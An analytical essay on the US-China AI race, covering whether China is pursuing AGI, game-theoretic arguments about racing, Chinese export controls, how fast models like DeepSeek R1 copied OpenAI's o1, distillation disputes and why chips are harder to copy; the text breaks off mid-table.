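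Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, went further than Lovely, arguing in The Wire China in 2025 that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". By their account, most of the government's influential advisers doubt that AGI is near and think today's methods are promising but probably inadequate. China's leaders had not made AGI a national target. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw a race to AGI only among American companies, which used the prospect of a Chinese AGI to justify it.

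The critics also predict that American racing will make China race. Each country's precautions look like threats to the other, which international relations scholars call a security dilemma. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives a small example. In July 2025 the researcher Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

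However, a model like Anthropic's Mythos would give China a reason to hurry even if American officials never used the word "race" again. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that Mythos's hacking abilities worried Beijing and led Chinese companies to seek their own versions.

### How the race story took hold in Washington

Transformer, drawing on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, traces the American fear of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan for China to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That same year, according to The New Yorker, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate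 after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors.

Defence contractors made similar arguments. Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. The Pentagon's AI budget request grew from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI won a $249 million contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Helberg, the commissioner who told Reuters that China was racing, has advised Palantir's chief executive and is now an under secretary of state.

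The idea that the first country to reach AGI would dominate permanently came later. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and five times as much Pentagon spending on AI. The Biden administration introduced its first chip controls a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Transformer reports that senior officials did not become preoccupied with AGI arriving suddenly and soon until after that release.

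Trump's officials still described AI as a race but changed what winning meant. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that America would win if the world ran on American technology. Nvidia could therefore cite the race as a reason to sell chips abroad, while Anthropic cited it as a reason to keep them from China. Opponents of regulation also cited the race. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models before release, warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

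An argument that supports both selling chips and withholding them gives a government little guidance, but companies that profit from a claim can still be right about it. Transformer accepts that some of the people who make this argument sincerely believe it. Transformer's main funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving, also funded work at two of the research organisations that influenced Biden's policy, so it has supported people on both sides.

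People who consider the rivalry real can also point to China's announced goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, says that this goal comes up in practically every congressional briefing on Chinese AI. Beijing does want to lead, and that is enough to support the weak version of the case for racing, which does not depend on China having an AGI programme.

The story also influences people who would like to slow down. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes a familiar argument that America must slow down but can't unless China does, and that China won't. Thompson often hears people in the industry defend American strategy on such grounds just after admitting they are not experts on China.

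### No finish line

In *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that competition in AI has no clear end, unlike the space race, which ended when astronauts walked on the Moon. A country that gets ahead in military AI keeps its advantage only until its rivals copy the technology. Arbel and Tokson see only a few ways to make the advantage permanent: conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it into lasting submission. If officials mean one of these by "winning", they want them to say so in public.

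Arbel and Tokson add that a leader that speeds up may also speed up its followers, because knowledge leaks. Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Some knowledge leaks much more slowly, and Arbel and Tokson accept that the makers of EUV machines and stealth aircraft have held their leads for decades.

Alvin Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American multinationals build technology businesses in China, makes a similar case in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. He distinguishes a race to a benchmark, which has one winner, from a contest to have the most widely used technology, which can have several winners and never ends. He also doubts that a short lead helps an army much. American forces reportedly planned recent operations against Iran with a 20-month-old model, because certifying a new one for classified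 work can take more than a year. His example is less persuasive for cyber defence, where a company can use a new model on the day it is finished.

The obvious objection to all this is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. If each round of improvement adds less than the one before, a follower that starts a year late stays a year behind, but that year matters less over time. If each round adds more, the follower falls further behind, and the race has something very like a finish line. Arbel and Tokson argue for the first outcome because they expect improvements to get harder to find, and chips and electricity to limit the pace, but they cannot rule out the second.

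Their argument therefore weakens the strong version of the case for racing but leaves the weak one mostly intact. They agree that an American lead is worth having, much as it would be in any other industry. But they reject using the race as an excuse not to weigh costs and benefits, as governments do for medicines, cars and coal-fired power stations.

### Why racing might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, grant the racers their main assumptions. Suppose superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and suppose governments understand this. China would then have every reason to stop an American project before it succeeded, by hacking it or by attacking its data centres and chip suppliers. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for America to avoid this, each of which undermines the case for racing:

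- China might not realise what superintelligence means. In that case it isn't racing, and America has no need to hurry.
- America might hide how close it is. That would be hard, because China could watch the buildings, the electricity use, the supply chains and the researchers.
- China might hold off because it expects to win. The race would then be so close that America could not spare time for safety.

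If America did gain a decisive lead, it would have a system able to overpower any army, the most dangerous kind to lose control of. Gaining that lead would also require AI to improve extremely fast, leaving very little time to find ways of controlling it. And if control held, the few people in charge of the system could overpower the rest of America as easily as they could China, which might end the democracy that Americans said they were racing to defend.

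*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes some of the same objections to Aschenbrenner. His plan assumes that China will not attack while America builds superintelligence, and that America can then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses. It also assumes that Washington will use part of its lead to improve safety, but Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares about safety.

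Rendall and colleagues are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a race would lead to war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over computing that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues worry more about a crisis over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, if one side thought the other was about to pull far ahead.

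Even if both countries want to hold back, they might still race because neither trusts the other. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with made-up scores, in which higher is better.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | 10 each | America 0, China 2 |
| **America races** | America 2, China 0 | 1 each |

This is a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would do better by racing whatever the other did.

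The scores also determine how much America must trust China for holding back to be the better choice. Let p be the probability America assigns to China holding back. America's expected score is 10p if it holds back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, if it races. Holding back is better if p is above one ninth, so even a very suspicious government should hold back.

Another example in *The Manhattan Trap* has the opposite result. America is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if America stops, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. So America goes ahead. It would stop only if it were at least 90 per cent sure that China would not build superintelligence.

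The two examples differ mainly in how good it is to win alone. In the table, a lone winner is only slightly better off than the loser, while in the other example America has a nine in ten chance of a good outcome. So two people can agree about China's intentions and still disagree about racing if one thinks superintelligence is much more dangerous than the other does.

Katzke and Futerman propose inspections to build trust. They expect a superintelligence project to look quite different from ordinary commercial AI, but that now seems doubtful. OpenAI, for example, uses its chips both to serve customers and to build new models, so an inspector would need to know what the chips were computing as well as where they were. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They are more hopeful about joint safety research.

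Graylin also recommends talks, and uses the same game under its older name, the stag hunt. He imagines the two countries eventually building superintelligence together, whereas Katzke and Futerman want neither country to race to build it. The governments have begun more modestly, with a dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents involving advanced AI, which AsiaOne reports they set up in September 2026. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Trump said after meeting Xi in November that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", though China's record of the meeting gives little detail.

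### What Beijing has said

Americans often cite the State Council's 2017 plan as proof of a race. It says that by 2030 China should reach world-leading levels in AI theory, technology and applications, and become the main centre of AI innovation. Lovely points out that it also sets a target of 1 trillion yuan for the size of the industry, or about $190 billion in today's money. That is less than one forecast for the American market alone in 2030. A government that expected AGI would presumably have aimed higher, although in 2017 few people anywhere expected AGI soon.

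Later statements mostly concern the economy. In 2024, Xi and other Politburo members drafted a reform resolution that dealt with development, dependence on foreign technology and oversight of AI's risks. Xi's call for "application-oriented" AI and the AI Plus programme followed in 2025. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, technologies that many countries shared. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials who want AI throughout the economy in forms they can monitor and steer.

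China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer reads this as cautious and uncommitted. It also notes that the usual Chinese term for AGI translates more literally as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a widely useful technology more than a machine that outperforms people at everything.

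In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative publication. The article didn't call for a slowdown and may express only the journal's own view. Still, it weakens the argument that nobody senior in Beijing takes superintelligence seriously.

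Public documents can't settle whether China is pursuing AGI, because a government with a secret AGI programme would leave it out of its Five-Year Plan. Hsu's private conversations suggest that China is more ambitious, including about AGI, than the documents indicate.

### What Chinese companies want

The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu all talk openly about building AGI. Zhipu now wants its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports, and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs also suggests that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence.

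Not everyone in the industry takes such talk seriously. An engineer at a large Chinese technology company, interviewed anonymously by the writer Afra for *Topology of "China AI"*, could name only one founder truly committed to AGI, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng. He agreed with Afra that others use the term because it brings prestige and government subsidies. That was one man's opinion in 2025, and the companies' recent work suggests more ambition. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July with 2.8 trillion parameters, ranked third on an independent index, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

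Chinese AI companies have much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu has raised around $2 billion in total, including its stock-market listing, which is less than a sixth of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. But most of the extra money would go on chips, and Chinese companies cannot freely buy the best ones. Their low spending could therefore result from the chip shortage, so it is poor evidence of low ambition.

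The government can influence these companies even if it did not choose their goals. The engineer said that DeepSeek has to clear its public statements with party officials in Hangzhou and that ministries are in direct contact with every leading company, but that officials have learned not to control the companies too tightly. Graylin says that neither government knew much about DeepSeek's advances before January 2025, and that Beijing has recently pressed leading developers to make their models run well on Chinese chips. City governments pay part of many developers' computing bills, so the state supports frontier work whether or not it wants AGI.

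Comparisons of America and China should match government with government and company with company. Critics sometimes compare the Chinese government's plans with American companies' ambitions instead, and conclude that only America is racing. The US government hasn't launched the Manhattan Project that the USCC wanted, and Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which a government set on reaching AGI first would be unlikely to do. If OpenAI's plans show that America is racing, DeepSeek's and Zhipu's plans show that China is too, though with fewer chips.

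### The October 2026 export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own controls on exporting AI technology. The draft would add 40 technologies to an existing list, 23 of them in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. It would ban the export of 14 and restrict the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, government or critical infrastructure. The draft also includes designs for AI chips that pack several pieces of silicon closely together.

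The controls have wide exceptions. AsiaOne reports that foreigners could still use restricted models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and that the controls would not apply to anything already published as open source or in academic papers. New open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, for example by systems that write malicious software on their own. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), the ministry also described the revision as routine and not directed at any country. The government took public comments until 15 November but required exporters to register some transfers immediately.

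A country that only copied foreign technology would have little use for such controls. Chinese analysts told Global Times that China once relied on imported technology but now also exports it, so it needs to keep core technology from leaking. The draft therefore suggests that Beijing thinks its companies have advances of their own to protect, which does not fit the view that China is content to follow other countries.

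The draft is much weaker evidence of a race to AGI. Solar technology is on the same list because China leads that industry, and nobody expects solar panels to give a decisive strategic advantage. A government that thought the next model might decide the balance of power would probably first stop companies from publishing their weights, but this draft makes publishing them fairly easy. Talks that Reuters reported in July are more suggestive. Officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

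### Choice or shortage?

From outside, it would be hard to tell a shortage of chips from a decision to let America go first. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) attributes the behaviour of Chinese developers to both industry constraints and government policy. To distinguish the effects of policy from those of the shortage, an observer has to look at decisions that the shortage doesn't force on Beijing.

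| Decision | If China has chosen to follow | If China wants AGI first but lacks chips | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to buy advanced foreign chips on offer | It can afford to refuse them | It buys all it can | It had bought no Nvidia H200s by spring 2026 |
| How to use scarce chips | Companies share them out | The state pools them for one project | Transformer finds no concerted move to pool them |
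| Whether to publish the best models | Companies keep publishing | The state keeps them secret | Mostly published, but officials have discussed limits |
| How to use plentiful Chinese chips | Mostly in factories and services | Mostly to train larger models | None yet |

China's handling of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, is the best evidence in the table that its government does not expect AGI within two years. Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip to China, but Beijing required Chinese companies to get permission before buying it. Graylin cites remarks by Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, suggesting that Nvidia had not sold any. If Beijing expected AGI that soon, it would be unlikely to turn down chips that could help build it.

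A more patient government might have refused the H200 even if it wanted to lead in AI. If Chinese leaders expect AGI in ten years, it makes sense to protect Huawei's market now, avoid depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off, and try to pull ahead later. The refusal is therefore strong evidence against a Chinese sprint, but little evidence either way about whether Beijing eventually wants to be first.

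The evidence on pooling is also less clear than it looks. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, reports that the new Five-Year Plan gives the central government more control over where data centres are built. That control could just be a way to prevent waste, after several provinces built far more capacity than they use. But it would also help Beijing combine computing power for a national project if it later decided to pursue one.

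The best test of China's intentions would be how it uses chips once it can make plenty of its own, because Beijing could no longer blame a shortage. This test is also the slowest, and by the time Chinese factories make enough advanced chips for it, America will have lost much of the compute advantage it would need to respond.

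## How quickly and cheaply AI models are copied

Whatever Beijing intends, following works only if Chinese companies can match American models quickly and for much less money. A follower's speed and costs depend partly on what the leader makes available, but it doesn't need the leader's models themselves. Without ever having the weights of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, DeepSeek released a rival 130 days after customers first saw o1.

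### What a follower can learn

Published papers spread general methods, as Google's transformer paper did, but they usually leave out failed attempts. The leading companies now publish little that a rival could use. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, data, hardware and training method out of its technical report and gave competition as one reason. Chinese developers have often published more than American ones, so American developers also learn some things from them.

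An open-weight release gives away the finished model. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes this from open source, which also includes the training data and code. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases came with its data recipe. The leaders keep their best models closed, so open-weight releases mostly help followers learn from each other.

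Competitors can see what a commercial model does and get hints about its size from its price and speed, but they learn little about how its developer made it. They can gain more through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. DeepSeek measured the benefit using its own R1 as the teacher. It trained one copy of a medium-sized Qwen model by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and another on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help. The first copy solved 47 per cent of the problems on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, and the second 73 per cent. But the student model must already have broad knowledge, and its developer doesn't learn how to build a better teacher. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the best existing models would still take stronger base models and more trial-and-error training.

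Staff who change jobs take tacit knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed and why a training run went wrong. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, used to work at OpenAI. DeepSeek seems to have needed few such recruits. In 2025, researchers at the Hoover Institution traced the backgrounds of about 200 people named on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China.

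Theft is the only route that could cut the lag to zero. Someone who stole a model's weights would have all its capabilities without paying to train it, though they would still need chips to run it and would not know how to build the next one. In 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but the weights were on a file-sharing site about a week later. Thieves may also want technical information other than weights. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets for taking documents about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres.

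### o1 and R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. Before answering, o1 produced a long chain of reasoning in which it could try an approach, find a mistake and start again, whereas earlier chat models began answering at once. OpenAI reported that the full version solved 74 per cent of the problems on the 2024 AIME, compared with 12 per cent for its earlier model GPT-4o.

OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. It published graphs showing that scores rose steadily with more of this training and with more time to think before answering. It also published a few complete chains of reasoning, but withheld the algorithm, the training problems and the amount of compute. Customers saw only a summary of the model's reasoning, and OpenAI listed competitive advantage among its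 reasons for hiding the full version.

That left outsiders to guess much of how o1 worked. Many suspected that it searched through a tree of possible steps, somewhat as a chess program does, or that OpenAI had trained a second model to grade each step. DeepSeek tried both ideas and reported that it could not make either work well, so it spent at least some of its own money on approaches that failed.

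DeepSeek succeeded with a simpler method. It took its V3 base model, released in December 2024, and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. The model produced a group of answers to each problem, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. DeepSeek had published this algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1. DeepSeek gave the model no worked solutions at this stage, but its AIME score rose from 16 to 71 per cent while its chains of reasoning grew much longer.

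The output of this first version, R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on several thousand readable examples, then added more rounds of training. It reported that R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, against 79.2 per cent for the full o1.

DeepSeek may have learned little more from o1 than that large-scale reinforcement learning was worth paying for. The method seems to have been fairly easy to find once people knew it existed. Moonshot published a reasoning model built in a broadly similar way within days of DeepSeek's R1, and researchers at Berkeley soon reproduced the basic effect in a small model, on an arithmetic game, for about $30.

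OpenAI suspected more direct copying, and said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek told reviewers of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published that September, that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs. It acknowledged that V3's training data included web pages containing text from OpenAI's models. Outsiders can't fully check either company's account.

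The lag between OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 depends on the starting date. Raschka puts it at 130 days, which is exactly the time from the o1 preview to R1's release. Counting from the release of the full o1 in December 2024 gives 46 days. Counting from November 2023, when Reuters reported on an OpenAI project called Q* that later reports linked to o1, gives 14 months.

The widely quoted cost of R1, about $6 million, is mostly the cost of one training run for V3. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours for that run and assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour, for a total of $5.576 million. In *Nature*, it put the extra training for R1 at $294,000. The V3 figure is based on rent rather than the chips' purchase price, and it leaves out salaries and, as DeepSeek stated, earlier research and experiments. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek's servers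 had cost about $1.6 billion, though the company could use them for many other projects.

Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took about 10 per cent of research compute at OpenAI and 23 per cent at MiniMax. If DeepSeek's share was somewhere between, the compute for all the work leading up to R1 cost roughly $25 million to $60 million. That is four to ten times the widely quoted figure, though still cheap by industry standards.

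OpenAI has never published what o1 cost, so nobody outside the company can calculate the imitation cost in the best-known case of AI copying.

### How far behind the followers are

Attempts to measure the lag include work by Epoch AI and by the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), as well as *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests.

| Who is following | When | Lag |
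|---|---|---|
| Chinese models (Epoch AI) | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Open-weight models (Epoch AI) | From January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI) | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Kimi K3, at release of its weights (Raschka) | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Open-weight models, public tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | Since R1 | 4 to 6 months |
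| Open-weight models, private tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | Since R1 | 8 to 10 months |

Some of the disagreement comes from how the gap is calculated. Raschka counts the days since a public closed model first reached the follower's score. This lag grows daily until the follower's next release, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. A figure taken on release day therefore understates the follower's usual lag. Epoch AI averages the gap over every day and treats two models as equal if they are within one point of each other. The largest gap in its data, 14 months, dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

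The choice of tests matters more. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the best American models, while CAISI's put it about eight months behind. CAISI estimates an ability score for each model and a difficulty for each question. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. Both models got 96 per cent on a public student mathematics contest, but on a programming test that CAISI built and kept private, DeepSeek's model got 44 per cent and OpenAI's got 78.

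Developers might train on published questions, by accident or on purpose, or work hardest on the skills that well-known tests measure. Easy tests also hide differences, because no model can score much above 96 per cent. CAISI is part of the US government, which would like America to be ahead, but it chose its tests before seeing the results, and the independent comparison of private tests found about the same lag.

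Moonshot's Kimi K3 showed how much impressions can change within a week. After Moonshot announced the model on 16 July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described American officials and executives who had taken comfort in estimates of a lag of six to 12 months. On the 35 tests that Moonshot published, K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 and its newer Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

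A week after the announcement, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested K3 on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. K3 never turned one into full control of the target, while the best American models succeeded on 20 of the 41 on average. K3 was therefore close to the frontier in some skills but well behind in one that governments care about greatly.

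Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global (2026). This is a gap in scores and doesn't measure how long a follower needs to close it, so it doesn't contradict these lags. The scores come from Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous answers. The top models score around 1,500 there, so a gap of 2.7 per cent means that people would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. Many questions people ask chatbots are too easy to show a difference between two good models.

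A government deciding whether to follow should give most weight to the private tests, because its factories and armed forces will have problems that no developer has practised on. By that measure, the lag in spring 2026 was probably nearer eight months than four. K3 and K3.1 Pro may have shortened it since, but Raschka's figure of 93 days comes from one index. Epoch AI changed the method behind its own index in November 2026, according to its *Our latest work*, so its next figures may not be comparable with those in the table.

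### Cheaper to run, cheaper to train

The cost of using AI at a fixed level of performance has fallen very fast. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of a PhD-level science exam. Answering 75 per cent of its questions correctly cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents.

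Other methods produce very different estimates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites price declines ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the listed price of the same model fell by only about 10 per cent a year. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by about half. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models produce much more text per task.

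These are all costs of running a model, and they are a poor guide to what a follower pays to build one. A developer can even spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run, by training a small model for unusually long so that it performs well.

The cost of training has fallen more slowly. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better methods had halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. DeepSeek's $6 million figure surprised commentators, who compared it with the more than $100 million that Sam Altman had given as the cost of GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022. Better methods explain much of that difference. At one halving every eight months, a model that cost $100 million in August 2022 would have cost any developer about $9 million by the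 end of 2024.

A follower only four months behind saves much less from this trend, about 30 per cent. It would still be paying some 70 per cent of the leader's costs, well above the 56 per cent at which following became worthwhile in the two-firm example. To save more, it has to skip experiments, distil, or be better at engineering than the leader.

Better training methods help the leader as well as its followers, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). When training gets more efficient, more companies can afford to reach a given level of capability, which the paper calls the access effect. Each company can also get better performance from its existing budget, which the paper calls the performance effect. The company with the most compute can therefore reach new capabilities while followers reach older ones.

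Suppose the leader spends $10 billion and the follower $1 billion, and efficiency doubles every eight months. After about 27 months the follower can build what the leader built at the start. By then the leader gets ten times as much from its $10 billion, so the follower is still 27 months behind. But Pilz, Heim and Brown note that the follower would catch up if performance reached a ceiling, and would fall further back if the leader kept the better methods to itself.

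Actual followers are much less than 27 months behind, even on private tests, although American companies have far more compute. This must be partly because the leaders divide their chips among customers, experiments and several models at once, and presumably also because followers copy them. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025 with less than a hundredth of the compute xAI had used for Grok 4 four months earlier, and came within about two and a half points of Grok 4's score. The compute figure for Grok 4 is speculative, and xAI used an unusually large amount. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored higher than either model with roughly an eighth of Grok 4's compute.

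The performance effect also limits what followers can earn, because customers who want last year's performance at a low price can often buy it from the leader. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models threaten the leaders less than they seem to, because the leaders' models keep getting cheaper at any given level of performance. CAISI's test supports him. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's small models, and the cost difference ranged from 53 per cent in DeepSeek's favour to 41 per cent in OpenAI's.

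### The distillation dispute

In February 2026 OpenAI told the House select committee on China that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on the work of American laboratories. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models, and it does not offer Claude in China.

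The three companies did not immediately respond to reporters. DeepSeek's fullest answer is still the one it gave *Nature*'s reviewers about OpenAI. Critics had little sympathy for Anthropic, which had agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion after training on pirated books.

The American government has sided with the companies. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign organisations, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation, and said the government would share information with American developers. The Chinese embassy rejected the accusation. In November the chairmen of two House committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models", and the House Homeland Security Committee's report recommends penalising those responsible.

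Anthropic's numbers don't settle whether they are right. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 per cent of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3. That is far too little to build a model's general knowledge, but the later stages of training need far fewer examples. DeepSeek taught its small models to reason with 800,000 examples, so MiniMax's 13 million exchanges could teach its model a great deal about programming or using software tools. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would help much less.

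The committee's conclusion is therefore plausible for some skills and companies, but too broad. Distillation doesn't explain R1-Zero's improvement in mathematics, which came from checking answers automatically. Distillation might help explain why followers do better on public tests than on private ones, if their models learn to imitate good answers to familiar kinds of question, though tuning to the tests would produce the same pattern.

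If distillation matters as much as the committee thinks, blocking it should make Chinese models fall further behind. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the lag could grow to as much as nine months. But the United States is tightening its chip controls at the same time, so a longer lag would not show which measure had caused it.

### What leaders now hide

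Leading AI developers have responded to copying by disclosing less. Stanford researchers score large developers on how much they disclose about their data, computing and other matters, and the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025.

Hiding a model's reasoning is the most direct defence against distillation, because a student model learns more from the reasoning than from the final answer. Competition has pushed companies both to reveal reasoning and to hide it. R1 showed its full reasoning, and within weeks OpenAI began giving users more detailed summaries of its own models' reasoning. In May 2025, Google replaced the raw reasoning of its Gemini models with summaries. Developers who had used the raw reasoning to debug their products complained.

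In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software. It limited access mainly because of the danger of misuse, but this also kept followers from testing and distilling the model. JPMorganChase reports that some people in China called Mythos a "reverse DeepSeek" because it showed that American models were further ahead than they had expected.

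Keeping Mythos from the public did not protect all of its lead. In April it was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small corporate network that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had built. By July, AISI and CAISI had found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 could also complete the attack, but only once in ten attempts, while the best American models on sale succeeded six or seven times. Moonshot could have learned from those public models, so the test doesn't show how well the company would have done if every model of that class had stayed private.

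Some of a developer's advantages stay hidden even when its model is on sale. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training continuously on feedback from their users. A follower can buy access to the improved model but not the record of millions of customers accepting or correcting the model's work, so it would need its own customers to collect similar feedback.

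Secrecy makes waiting more expensive, because a follower that sees only summaries and final answers has to repeat more of the leader's experiments. It also makes the measured lags less informative, since they leave out any months in which the leader used a new model privately. Those months may have been most of the delay with o1. If the Q* reports described an early version, OpenAI worked on the model in private for about ten months, and DeepSeek matched the preview little more than four months after its release.

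## Why chips are harder to copy than models

A rival can buy or smuggle Nvidia's best AI chip, strip it down layer by layer and photograph the circuits under an electron microscope. Some companies specialize in this kind of analysis. The photographs show the circuit design but very little about the temperatures, gases and timings that the factory used, and a factory that gets those wrong produces wafers full of defective chips. A stolen AI model, by contrast, works as soon as someone loads it onto suitable computers.

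### A thousand steps

A factory builds chips on a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto the film, washes part of the film away and etches the pattern into the material underneath. Then it adds new material, polishes the surface flat and starts the next layer. An advanced chip has dozens of layers and takes more than 1,000 steps over about three months.

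Nearly all of the steps in making a chip have to work. If each of 1,000 steps ruins one chip in a thousand, only 37 per cent of the chips survive to the end. If each step ruins one in ten thousand, 90 per cent survive.

The share of chips that work, called the yield, also depends on their size. A single flaw can ruin a chip, and a bigger chip is more likely to have one. If flaws occur at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, a chip of area A works with probability e^(−D×A).

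A wafer that costs $15,000 to process has room for 64 chips of 8 square centimetres, close to the biggest that today's machines can print, or 140 chips of half that size.

| Flaws per square centimetre | Large chips that work | Cost of each | Small chips that work | Cost of two |
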